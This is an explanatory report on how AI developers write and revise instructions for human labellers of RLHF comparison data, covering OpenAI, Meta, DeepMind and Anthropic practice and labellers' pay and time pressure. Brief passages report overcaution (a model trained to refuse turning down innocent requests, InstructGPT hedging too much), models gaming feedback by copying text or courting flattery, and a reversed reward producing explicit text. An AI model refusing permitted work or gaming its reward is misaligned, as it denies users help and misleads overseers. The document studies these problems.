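Labellers still have to judge what counts as "much" or "slightly", and they can apply instructions differently even when they find them clear. All 19 labellers who replied to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do, but labellers on the project disagreed on about 27 per cent of comparisons.

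A second set of instructions, for judging whether the model continued rude or offensive text respectfully, contains what looks like an editing mistake. Labellers first read that they will rate toxicity and continuity (how plausibly the text continues) from 0 to 2. OpenAI then defines continuity scores of 1, 4 and 7, with 7 the best. A later ranking rule treats a continuation that scores 2 for continuity as plausible, although 2 is near the bottom of the seven-point scale. Most likely someone changed the scale and missed the other references. A labeller could probably work out what OpenAI meant, but a reviewer who tries a few tasks using only the document should catch such mistakes before labellers see them.

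### Two orders of priority for one model

For training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about".

OpenAI did not train the model to put harmlessness first because such a model has to refuse some requests, and OpenAI had not worked out which. Toxic text is harmful in a chatbot, but a developer may need examples of it to build a toxicity detector. Since applications carry different risks, Ouyang and colleagues thought that what a model refuses should probably be configurable when people use it. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would start turning down innocent requests. The team put these decisions off and put harmlessness first only when evaluating the model.

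In an invented example, a user writes, "I took two paracetamol tablets an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take ibuprofen as well?" The cautious answer is that combining medicines can carry risks and the user should ask a pharmacist. The detailed answer is that most adults can take both, because the two drugs work differently. It includes the usual dose of ibuprofen but leaves out the warning that people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease may need to avoid it.

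Under the training order, the labeller first considers which answer helps the user more. That is the detailed answer, because the cautious one doesn't answer the question.

Under the evaluation order, the labeller starts with truth and harm. What both answers say is accurate, but the missing warning makes the detailed one somewhat less safe. The labeller then checks the exception. The detailed answer is much more helpful and arguably only slightly less harmless, but the exception does not apply to medical questions, so the labeller ranks the cautious answer higher. This reverses the label, although the prompt, answers and labeller are the same.

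The third condition, whether the domain is high-stakes, decides which answer wins. Suppose the user asks instead how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The cautious answer is to call a professional cleaner, and the detailed one gives a good method but omits the advice to test it on a hidden patch. Carpet cleaning is not a high-stakes domain, so this time the detailed answer wins under both orders.

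A developer that mixes labels made under the two orders can waste both sets. If half the labellers prefer the detailed medical answer and half prefer the cautious one, the reward model's best prediction is a 50 per cent chance for each, so it gives them equal scores and doesn't learn which one the developer wants. A buyer who reuses old comparisons therefore needs to know which instructions the labellers followed.

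A third answer that gave both the dose and the warning would probably beat the cautious one under either order. But labellers comparing answers can only choose among those the model has produced, so a developer that wants the third answer may have to pay someone to write it as a demonstration.

### Asking about one quality at a time

Meta avoided part of this conflict when it collected comparisons for Llama 2, released in 2023. It gave labellers separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and collected the two kinds of judgement separately. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could therefore count as helpful in one task and unsafe in the other. For the safety comparisons, Meta also told labellers to focus on adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad behaviour.

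Labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. They then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The last option served some of the purpose of a tie, but labellers still had to choose an answer.

Meta used these four steps in training by adding a margin, m, to the usual penalty for the reward model:

penalty = -ln(sigmoid(r(chosen) - r(rejected) - m))

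The margin is larger when the labeller records a stronger preference. In the earlier invoice example, the reward model scored the chosen email one point above the other. A margin of 1 raises the penalty for that pair from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers differed clearly.

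The strength scale also showed which labels carried little information. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7 per cent of the pairs they had marked "significantly better". On pairs marked "negligibly better or unsure", it agreed on 54.7 per cent, not much better than chance. These pairs are probably hard for people too, since Meta reported that labellers agreed with one another less on them.

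In the safety task, labellers also recorded which of the answers were safe. In 18 per cent of the safety data only the chosen answer was safe, in 47 per cent both were safe, and in 35 per cent both were unsafe. Meta left out any pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer. Filtering the data afterwards gives safety priority without relying on labellers to apply that rule consistently, but it also removes any evidence that they disagreed with it.

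When labellers judge helpfulness and safety separately, someone must still decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In Meta's design, the research team decides this when it combines the scores of the two reward models, and can change the decision without buying new labels. Under OpenAI's instructions, each labeller makes the decision for every comparison. Meta's approach needs more labels, because a pair judged only for helpfulness contains no safety judgement.

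DeepMind divided the question further for Sparrow, a research chatbot that Glaese and colleagues described in 2022. They wrote 23 rules for its behaviour, including one against giving medical advice. People tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. These judgements show which rule was broken, and the team can add or reword a rule without rewriting its whole definition of a good answer. But an answer can obey every rule and still be useless, so DeepMind also collected people's preferences between answers.

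The headache question produces different labels under these designs:

| Design | What the labeller judges | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Helpfulness before truthfulness and harmlessness | Detailed answer preferred |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, no exception for medical advice | Cautious answer preferred |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | How well each answer fulfils the request | Detailed answer preferred, perhaps "significantly better" |
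| Llama 2, safety | Which answer is safer | Cautious answer preferred, though both may count as safe |
| Sparrow, rule on medical advice | Whether an answer breaks the rule | Detailed answer breaks it |

### The developer's standard or the labeller's opinion

Bai and colleagues gave labellers much looser instructions for Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. They mostly let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In one task, labellers picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

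*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) gives a complete example of a similarly loose brief, partly based on OpenAI's instructions. It defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Labellers rate each pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). They are also given a few specific defects to look for, such as answers that only state that the model can do the task, or that contain both sides of a conversation nobody asked for.

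An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so Lambert tells labellers who think two answers deserve a tie to choose 4 or 5. But he defines 4 as a slight preference for the first answer and 5 as a slight preference for the second. A developer who later reduces the ratings to a choice between the two answers can't tell a labeller who saw no difference from one who saw a small one.

Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished prescriptive from descriptive labelling instructions. The people who commission the data use prescriptive instructions when they want every labeller to apply a single standard they have chosen, and descriptive instructions when they want to record what the labellers themselves think. In an experiment on hate speech, labellers who followed detailed prescriptive guidelines agreed with each other far more often than those who gave their own views.

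The labellers agreed more under prescriptive instructions because they were applying someone else's rules. They would have agreed just as well on a bad standard, so the higher agreement does not make their labels more correct. Suppose six out of ten labellers prefer the detailed answer to the headache question and four prefer the cautious one. Under prescriptive instructions, this split means that somebody has made a mistake or the instructions are unclear, whereas under descriptive instructions it is the information the labels are meant to record. A reward model that learned this split exactly would score the detailed answer about 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance that a labeller will prefer it.

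Prescriptive instructions suit a developer that wants its model to follow a policy. A company that has decided how its assistant should handle medical questions gains little from learning that labellers disagree. It can also test labellers with gold questions, which have a known accepted answer, because the instructions determine what is correct. But it doesn't see where labellers might reasonably disagree, and it depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the policy. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases.

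Descriptive instructions are better for finding out which of two poems people enjoy. But they make careless work harder to detect, because an odd choice may be a sincere opinion. They also require some thought about whose opinions to collect, and several labels per item, because one labeller's preference cannot show how divided people are. OpenAI used a single labeller for most InstructGPT comparisons because of cost.

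Many instructions combine rules with labellers' own judgement. OpenAI sets an order of priorities, then tells labellers to use their best judgement and asks which answer they would rather receive. Lambert lists as an open question whether labellers follow the instructions or their own values. A developer that can't tell won't know whether to rewrite the instructions when labellers disagree or treat the disagreement as information about people's preferences.

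### What labellers copy from examples

Worked examples make an abstract rule easier to apply, but labellers can also copy features of the examples that the author never meant to teach. Parmar and colleagues studied this effect, which they called instruction bias, in 14 datasets built to test language understanding. The examples in the instructions often shared recognisable patterns, and crowd workers repeated those patterns in the items they wrote. Models trained on the data then had trouble with questions that departed from the patterns.

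Their evidence concerns people writing test items, which is closest to writing prompts and demonstrations. A labeller who only chooses between two answers has less opportunity to copy a sentence pattern, but could still infer from the examples that the buyer likes longer answers or bullet points.

Some examples in Mercor's guide to writing instructions don't make clear what labellers should learn from them. In one pair, the good explanation of photosynthesis is three sentences long and the bad one is "it's how plants make food from sunlight". Mercor presumably objects to the casual style and lack of detail, but a labeller might conclude that short answers are bad, even for a user who wants a single line. Another pair, meant to show good and bad use of language, has the same prompt and answer under both headings, so labellers can't learn the difference from it.

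A buyer can make labellers less likely to copy incidental features of the examples, such as length, by choosing examples that differ in everything except the point at issue. If the rule concerns accuracy, the accurate answer should be the shorter one in one example and the longer one in another. Adding a sentence to explain each choice also helps, because labellers then know why the answer won.

Instructions can also fail by leaving something out. Lambert gives flattery as an example of a bias that buyers often don't think to mention in their criteria. Labellers who like being agreed with may then reward it without noticing. Rules can also overcorrect. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they instructed labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

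### When to skip and when to ask

No set of written instructions covers every case. Labellers marked 7.9 per cent of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison training data as ambiguous. OpenAI asked them to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. It also generally told them to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make, and they could ask researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI describes its guidance as a combination of written instructions, direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations, so the surviving document is only part of the guidance its labellers received.

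Under Lambert's brief, labellers who don't know a topic should do some light research or skip the task. In the course slides, they flag the pair for review. Skipping takes little time, but it leaves less data on the hardest questions. If everyone without medical knowledge skips the headache question, a larger share of the dataset will be questions that anyone can judge. Flagging keeps the item but takes expert time. If labellers flagged 8 per cent of a batch of 5,000 comparisons, a reviewer spending five minutes on each of the 400 items would need about 33 hours.

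TechCrunch reported in December 2024, based on internal correspondence it had seen, that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could no longer skip prompts that required expertise they did not have. Under new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Google responded that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms and were one source of feedback among several.

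The new rule produces a label for every specialised prompt, but some of those labels will reflect only whether the answer reads well. If the developer keeps the scores but discards the notes, it can no longer tell an informed judgement of a medical answer from an uninformed one.

### Published specifications and leaked standards

Some developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave. Mercor recommends one of them, OpenAI's Model Spec, as an example of a first-rate style guide. In the first edition, from May 2024, OpenAI said it intended to use the document to guide researchers and data labellers who create data for RLHF. It had not yet used the document in that form, though parts came from material it had already used for RLHF.

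A specification can settle some questions of style that labellers would otherwise decide by taste. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) describes a setting called "interactive", which is on by default. When it is on, the model uses formatting and a chatty style, and asks clarifying questions. When it is off, the model uses minimal formatting and includes only the requested content. A labeller who knows the setting can tell whether a friendly opening sentence is good or bad. Without that information, two labellers could disagree about the opening while both following the specification.

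Labellers would need a rating scale, a workflow and a rule on when to skip, in addition to the general principles. A buyer has to turn those principles into a question that someone can answer about two particular responses, and different buyers could do this differently. Lambert points out that outsiders cannot check whether labels follow a published specification or whether the trained model reflects them, because companies keep the data secret.

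In 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta standard of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when building and training the company's AI products. Some passages permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

According to Reuters, Meta's standards set the limit of what the company would accept, and did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. Such a document helps a labeller decide whether an answer is allowed, but gives little help in choosing between two allowed answers. If a buyer gives labellers only the limits, they have to rely on their own preferences, and may choose a barely allowed answer because it is livelier than a safer one.

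## Training labellers and revising instructions during delivery

Research teams rarely foresee which sentences in their instructions labellers will interpret differently. They find out by labelling a sample of items themselves, giving labellers the same items and comparing the results. They then discuss the disagreements with the labellers, revise the instructions and test the revision on the next batch.

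### From a disagreement to a new rule

In an invented example, a research team labels 50 pairs of replies to customers' questions, and a labeller does the same 50 without seeing the team's choices. They differ on 14. In eight of these, the labeller chose a reply containing advice the customer hadn't asked for. The labeller considered the extra advice generous, but the researchers considered it padding. In four others, the labeller missed a factual error. In the remaining two, the labeller was right because the researchers had misread the question.

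Only the eight disagreements about advice need a new rule. The team might write that unrequested advice counts against a reply unless leaving it out could cost the customer money or put them in danger. The four missed errors suggest that the labeller needs more time or knowledge, which a longer document won't provide. The team also has to correct its own two mistakes, or it will teach them to the next group of labellers.

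Testing the new rule requires new pairs, because people who took part in the discussion will remember the old ones. The team should include some pairs without unrequested advice, since labellers who have just read a rule against padding may start to mark down useful detail.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an unusually thorough version of this loop, which OpenAI used to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same task, discussed the disagreements, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group.

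New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of items. For some comparisons, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The instructions ranked six qualities of a summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, but gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. Labellers would learn how to do that "through practice and feedback on our website".

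During the main work, 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see where labellers disagreed and show them those cases. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeller by video call. Labellers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, which revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

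The best evidence in favour of discussing disagreements comes from the researchers' own labels. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from one researcher giving way to another. The 95 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often they would agree on the next pair before discussing it.

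### What the vendor needs from the buyer

A vendor can only train labellers to apply decisions that the buyer has made. The vendor needs examples that give the reason for each choice, and someone on the research team who can settle questions before labellers have guessed the answers on many items. More training will not help if two researchers give the vendor different answers.

The vendor also needs to know quickly whether its data improved the model. Labellers can follow the instructions perfectly and still produce data from which the model learns nothing new. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that demonstrations from different vendors and labelling platforms led to markedly different model performance, but it doesn't name the vendors or give figures.

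Training a reward model on each batch of comparisons is one way to get early evidence, because it takes much less work than a full round of RLHF. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch and tested how often its reward models picked the answer the labeller had chosen. Its helpfulness reward model was about 63 per cent accurate on helpfulness data. With 1,000 test comparisons, the margin of error at that accuracy is about three percentage points either way, so the vendor can learn very little from a one-point drop after a new batch. Pooling the test sets from several batches, as Meta did, narrows the margin.

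Reading a small sample can also change what a buyer orders. Touvron and colleagues compared human-written and model-written answers in 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often as good. They concluded that they could move labelling effort from demonstrations to comparisons.

Labellers also need a way to stop the work when something has gone badly wrong. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment on making text more cheerful, a change to the code accidentally reversed the reward. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only that, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They later suggested giving labellers an equivalent of the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory halt the production line.

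### Two attempts at summarising Reddit

That experiment was part of OpenAI's earlier project, which also covered summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes briefing Scale AI with short written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The Reddit instructions said that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the post.

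Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers. It then took items on which several of them agreed, mixed these into the work of a larger pool of freelancers, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This method tests whether freelancers agree with the trusted group, so if that group has misunderstood the researchers, the test will favour freelancers who share the misunderstanding. Scale sometimes checked quality against a small number of the researchers' own labels.

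Labellers picked the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues write in their main text that they agreed with Scale's labellers on 38 per cent of sentiment items and 46 per cent of Reddit summaries. But a table in their appendix lists those as the rates at which labellers agreed with each other, and puts agreement between researchers and labellers at 44 per cent for sentiment and 38 per cent for summaries. The table is probably right, since it lists every kind of pair separately with a margin of error. Either way, labellers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

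| | Sentiment, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Best of four | Best of four | Better of two |
| Agreement by chance | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |
| Researcher and labeller | 44% | 38% | 77% |

The 2020 figures come from the project with closer supervision. The rise from 38 to 77 per cent exaggerates the improvement, because it is easier to agree on one of two summaries than on one of four. Correcting for chance would make the rates more comparable, but it would not account for other differences. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. The summaries also came from different models, and the choice of pairs strongly affects agreement. In the 2020 project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65 per cent for the weakest labellers on the hardest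 pairs to 85 per cent for the best on the easiest.

Comparing labellers with researchers within each project avoids most of these problems. In the 2019 project, researchers agreed with labellers on Reddit summaries 23 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. In the 2020 project, they agreed with labellers four points more often, a difference within the margin of error. By this measure, the labellers in the 2020 project had learned to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did.

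The 2019 models learned to summarise by copying. The one trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying.

The researchers suggested two explanations. One is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model to be accurate, compared with 11 of 30 from a model that paraphrased more. Labellers who preferred the copying model may have been following the instructions.

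This does not explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The other explanation is that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is quick to do. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality had probably limited their results. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues likewise blamed a mismatch between what the researchers wanted the model to learn and what the labellers had judged.

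The 2020 project supports this explanation more clearly for Reddit than for news. Its labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. Some of the 2019 labellers' preference for copied news may therefore have been justified. On Reddit, the 2019 labellers had preferred copied opening sentences to human-written summaries 97 per cent of the time, but such copying did poorly in 2020. Part of the change could be due to the human summaries, since the 2020 project used only those within a narrow range of lengths and filtered the posts for quality.

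In 2019, the pace of collection made problems harder to catch. The researchers retrained the reward model repeatedly while labels were still arriving, and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for labellers. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, training might already have used some of that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had ended. In the second project, they sent labellers large batches and retrained between them, which left time for checks.

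OpenAI also moved from a model with 774 million parameters to ones with up to 6.7 billion, and started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human-written summaries, so the better summaries of 2020 can't be credited to labeller training alone. The agreement rates are better evidence that the training helped, because they measure the labellers directly, but OpenAI never tested close supervision while holding everything else constant.

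### Choosing labellers and replacing them

For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed labellers who could judge a much wider range of requests, some on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often their own labels matched the candidates'. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

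The researchers looked for 75 per cent agreement on flagging and comparisons, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

Meta's tests for Llama 2 were longer. Candidates first sat a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. In a second test, of 42 questions, 80 per cent of their answers had to match Meta's criteria. In a third, they graded and ranked answers, and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Finally, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, which Meta marked by hand.

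A pass mark of more than 26 out of 31, or at least 87 per cent, is well above OpenAI's 75 per cent but isn't necessarily stricter, because that depends on how hard the questions are. The researchers on the 2020 summarisation project agreed with each other on only 73 per cent of ordinary comparisons, so most of them would probably have failed an 87 per cent test made up of those comparisons. A buyer who sets a high pass mark needs questions with fairly clear answers, and should not expect the same agreement on real work.

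OpenAI's screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. With margins of error of about 1.5 points, the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. This doesn't show that screening made the labels worse, because OpenAI selected people for their agreement with researchers and their sensitivity to harm, not for agreement with each other. The two groups may also have judged different items or worked under different versions of the instructions.

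The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and tested them on the fifth's. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent on the group left out, compared with 72.4 per cent on the groups used for training. Replacing a fifth of a vendor's team might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, provided the new people receive the same training. New labellers who receive only the written instructions miss what their predecessors learned in the chat room.

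### Why Meta collected comparisons every week

Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in fourteen weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning it used its newest chat models to write the answers being compared. The chat model's answers changed as it improved, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions this way.

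A delay by either the vendor or the developer breaks this cycle. Suppose model A generates answers on Monday, labellers compare them by Friday, and the developer uses the results to train model B the following week. If the vendor delivers two weeks late, the developer can wait, which leaves its researchers and computers idle, or continue with the comparisons it has. If it continues, the late labels arrive while model C is in training and concern answers that C may no longer give. If the developer's own training run is late, it must either give up the labellers' time or have them compare more answers from model A, the same choice faced by the laboratory that booked its mathematicians too early.

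Meta's first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and its last contained 249,356. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to new labellers joining and existing ones getting faster. Starting small also limits how much data is collected under faulty instructions. Meta had collected only about 20 per cent of its comparisons halfway through the fourteen batches, so instructions revised at that point would have applied to the remaining four-fifths, compared with half if the batches had been equal.

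Meta also asked labellers to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply as the models improved and more pairs contained two good answers. A vendor's agreement rate could therefore fall from one month to the next even if its labellers were working as well as before.

Repeating the same kind of comparison in each batch helps to show whether the work has become harder or the labellers have changed. In most batches of the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues included summaries from one fixed model alongside human-written ones. The rate at which labellers preferred one source over the other stayed roughly constant. A change in that rate would probably have been a sign that their standards had shifted.

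### Labels made under old instructions

When instructions change, the team must decide what to do with the labels already delivered. Ouyang and colleagues amended instructions that were confusing or inconsistent, but in describing these changes they don't say what they did with earlier labels. They also added and removed questions during the project, so some prompts have no answer in some fields. Missing answers are easier to handle because they don't contradict new ones.

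Take the earlier example of a buyer who asked for the more thorough answer, got a long-winded model, and changed the rule after three of six batches. The buyer has 7,500 usable comparisons from before the change and will receive 13,250 after it. Suppose that on pairs where the two rules conflict, the longer answer won 90 per cent of the time before the change and wins 10 per cent afterwards, and that such pairs are equally common in every batch. If the buyer keeps everything, a reward model that fits the combined labels will predict these chances that a labeller prefers the longer answer:

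| Labels in training | Predicted preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Batches 1–3 | 90% |
| Batches 1–4 | 61% |
| Batches 1–5 | 47% |
| Batches 1–6 | 39% |
| Batches 4–6 only | 10% |

After the first batch under the new rule, the reward model still scores the longer answer higher. By the end of the contract it scores the shorter answer higher, but by much less than the buyer wanted. Labellers who followed the new rule correctly could then be blamed for a language model that is still too wordy.

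**Keep.** The buyer can keep old labels if the revision affects few pairs, or only makes explicit what most labellers were already doing. To find out, it can have labellers judge a sample again, but some labels will change even if the rule doesn't. The buyer therefore needs to give some of the sample to labellers using the old instructions and some to labellers using the new ones. Suppose 25 per cent of labels change under the old instructions and 40 per cent under the new. If labellers are equally consistent under both, the share of pairs whose answer the new rule reverses, d, follows from:

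25% + d × (75% - 25%) = 40%, so d = 30%

The calculation multiplies d by only 50 points because inconsistent labelling hides some of the reversals. With 200 pairs in each half of the sample, the estimate is rough but good enough to distinguish a clarification from a new policy. At the example's price of $16.67 per comparison, the test would cost about $6,700.

Stiennon and colleagues still included the 10,790 comparisons from their first reward model when they trained their last, although their procedures had become stricter in the meantime. They also found that dropping labels in which labellers had little confidence made the reward model worse, and that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. This is evidence for keeping noisy labels made to roughly the same standard, but not for keeping labels that consistently follow a rule the buyer has abandoned,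 because those errors are all in the same direction and don't average out.

If the new rule affects only some kinds of item, the buyer can filter those out and keep the rest. For example, comparisons of poems are still usable after a change in the policy on medical advice. The buyer should choose what to remove based on the prompt and the answers, not on which answer won. If it removes every old pair in which the longer answer won, the remaining old pairs will all favour the shorter one, and the model may become curt. Removing all pairs with a large difference in length avoids this.

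Labellers can relabel the old pairs under the new rule. This keeps the prompts, which matters if experts wrote them, but the answers still come from an older model. For ordinary prompts, labellers' time may be better spent comparing new answers from the current model. A language model could also relabel the old pairs at lower cost, if the buyer trusts its judgement. Demonstrations are easier to save, because an editor can often correct an answer without rewriting it.

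Discarding old labels makes sense if the new rule reverses many of them and the buyer can't identify which. It is the most expensive choice per usable comparison, but the buyer may have to do it if nobody recorded which version of the instructions each labeller followed. The date of a label doesn't always show the version, because some labellers may keep using the old instructions for days after the buyer sends new ones. Recording the version number with every label avoids this problem at almost no cost.

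The buyer should update its test set before judging the new data. If the test labels still follow the old rule, a reward model that has correctly learned to prefer shorter answers will appear less accurate, and the research team may reverse a revision that worked.

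## Pay, time limits and incentives inside labelling firms

When new instructions make each task take longer, the contract determines how the buyer and vendor split the extra cost, but the vendor can pass its share on to the labellers.

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes the usual sequence. A laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, then stop while the laboratory finds out how the data affects its model. The laboratory then asks for something slightly different. Tasks now take longer, so the vendor's quote is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or tries to make the chemists work faster.

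Suppose a vendor charges a laboratory $500 for a rubric that it expects to take five hours at $60 an hour. The vendor pays the labeller $300 and keeps $200 for its other costs and profit. If new instructions stretch the work to seven hours, the vendor pays $420 and keeps $80. To keep $200 without renegotiating the price, it can lower the rate to about $43 an hour, or keep paying $60 but only for five hours. The laboratory still pays $500, so it may never learn that the labeller now has a reason to rush.

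### Time limits and unpaid hours

A labeller paid $5 per comparison earns $15 an hour by spending twenty minutes on each and $50 an hour by spending six. Checking facts is the easiest part to drop, because a reviewer will notice the omission only by repeating the check. Piece rates also reward labellers for skipping harder items.

Hourly pay removes this reward for speed, but vendors often add a target time for each task. If careful work takes fifteen minutes and the target is ten, the labeller can skip checks, go over the target and risk losing pay, or work the last five minutes unpaid.

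One of Dzieza's interviewees, a television writer he calls Chris, did some of his work for Mercor unpaid. Mercor tracked his time with software called Insightful, and he switched it off while he read instructions and whenever he passed the target time. He had seen colleagues admit in the project's chat that a tricky task had taken them too long, and they were gone the next day. Unpaid work like this protects the quality of the item, but the vendor's records then understate how long the item took. Managers who see that everyone finishes within the limit may conclude that they can shorten it.

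A retail expert on another Mercor project had to write requests that a model would fail to carry out. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt harder for them, then asked another chatbot to make the text sound more human. The resulting prompt may well make a model fail, but it is less likely to be a problem that someone in retail has faced.

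Tasks of this kind also get harder as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory he asked about. Everyone on the project had the same trouble. A vendor that judges labellers by output would have recorded this as a fall in productivity.

In October 2026 the Turkish news site bianet published the account of a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked through a vendor for a leading AI laboratory. She said the laboratory sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she was not paid for work that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Her billed hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks, when she spent much of her remaining time refreshing the screen in case a task appeared. Her account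 suggests that time pressure can come from clients as well as vendors.

Unpaid waiting rewards whoever claims a task first, who may not be the person best qualified to do it. Unpaid training gives labellers a reason to skim the instructions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, suggests that both problems are widespread among respondents. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent of respondents were paid for waiting. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce that to about $13.60 an hour, and eight to about $11.75.

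In TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. These are workers' opinions of their own accuracy, and nobody compared them with the labels. Taking part was voluntary, and one aim stated on the form was to help build worker power, so workers with grievances probably had more reason to fill it in.

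Google's raters have complained about time limits for years. In Fortune (2023), a rater said that an AI system flagged people for taking too long to assess AI. Google disputed that this happened and said that its vendor, Appen, was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond. More recently, a GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, according to an extract quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Much of her work involved distressing content. Ten minutes is not long enough to check a page of medical claims, though it may be enough to judge the tone of a short reply. Google says, as it did in the earlier dispute over skipping prompts, that such ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

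### Scores, removals and sudden pauses

A quality score rewards labellers for whatever the reviewer marks highly. This works if the instructions are clear. If they keep changing, labellers are safest guessing the reviewer's taste and avoiding unusual answers, even good ones. Victoria's team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or new guidelines, and some had "Don't tag me!" on their profiles. When Chris and his colleagues asked for guidance, they could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the caption "Use your judgment", though they might lose the job if they judged wrongly. If labellers guess instead of asking, the research team never finds out that its instructions have a gap.

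Vendors can also remove people without giving a reason. On DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform, removed workers log in to find no tasks and a support button that no longer works. Workers call this the "dash of death". A labeller removed for bad work doesn't learn what was wrong with it, and neither do colleagues who hear about the removal. Workers who fear removal learn to hide time overruns and doubts.

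Pauses between projects encourage labellers to work as long as they can when tasks are available. A writer called Katya lost her first Mercor project within days of joining. When the next offer came, at half past six on a Sunday evening, she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Tired people make more mistakes. Labellers who have learned a buyer's standard also disperse during a pause of several weeks.

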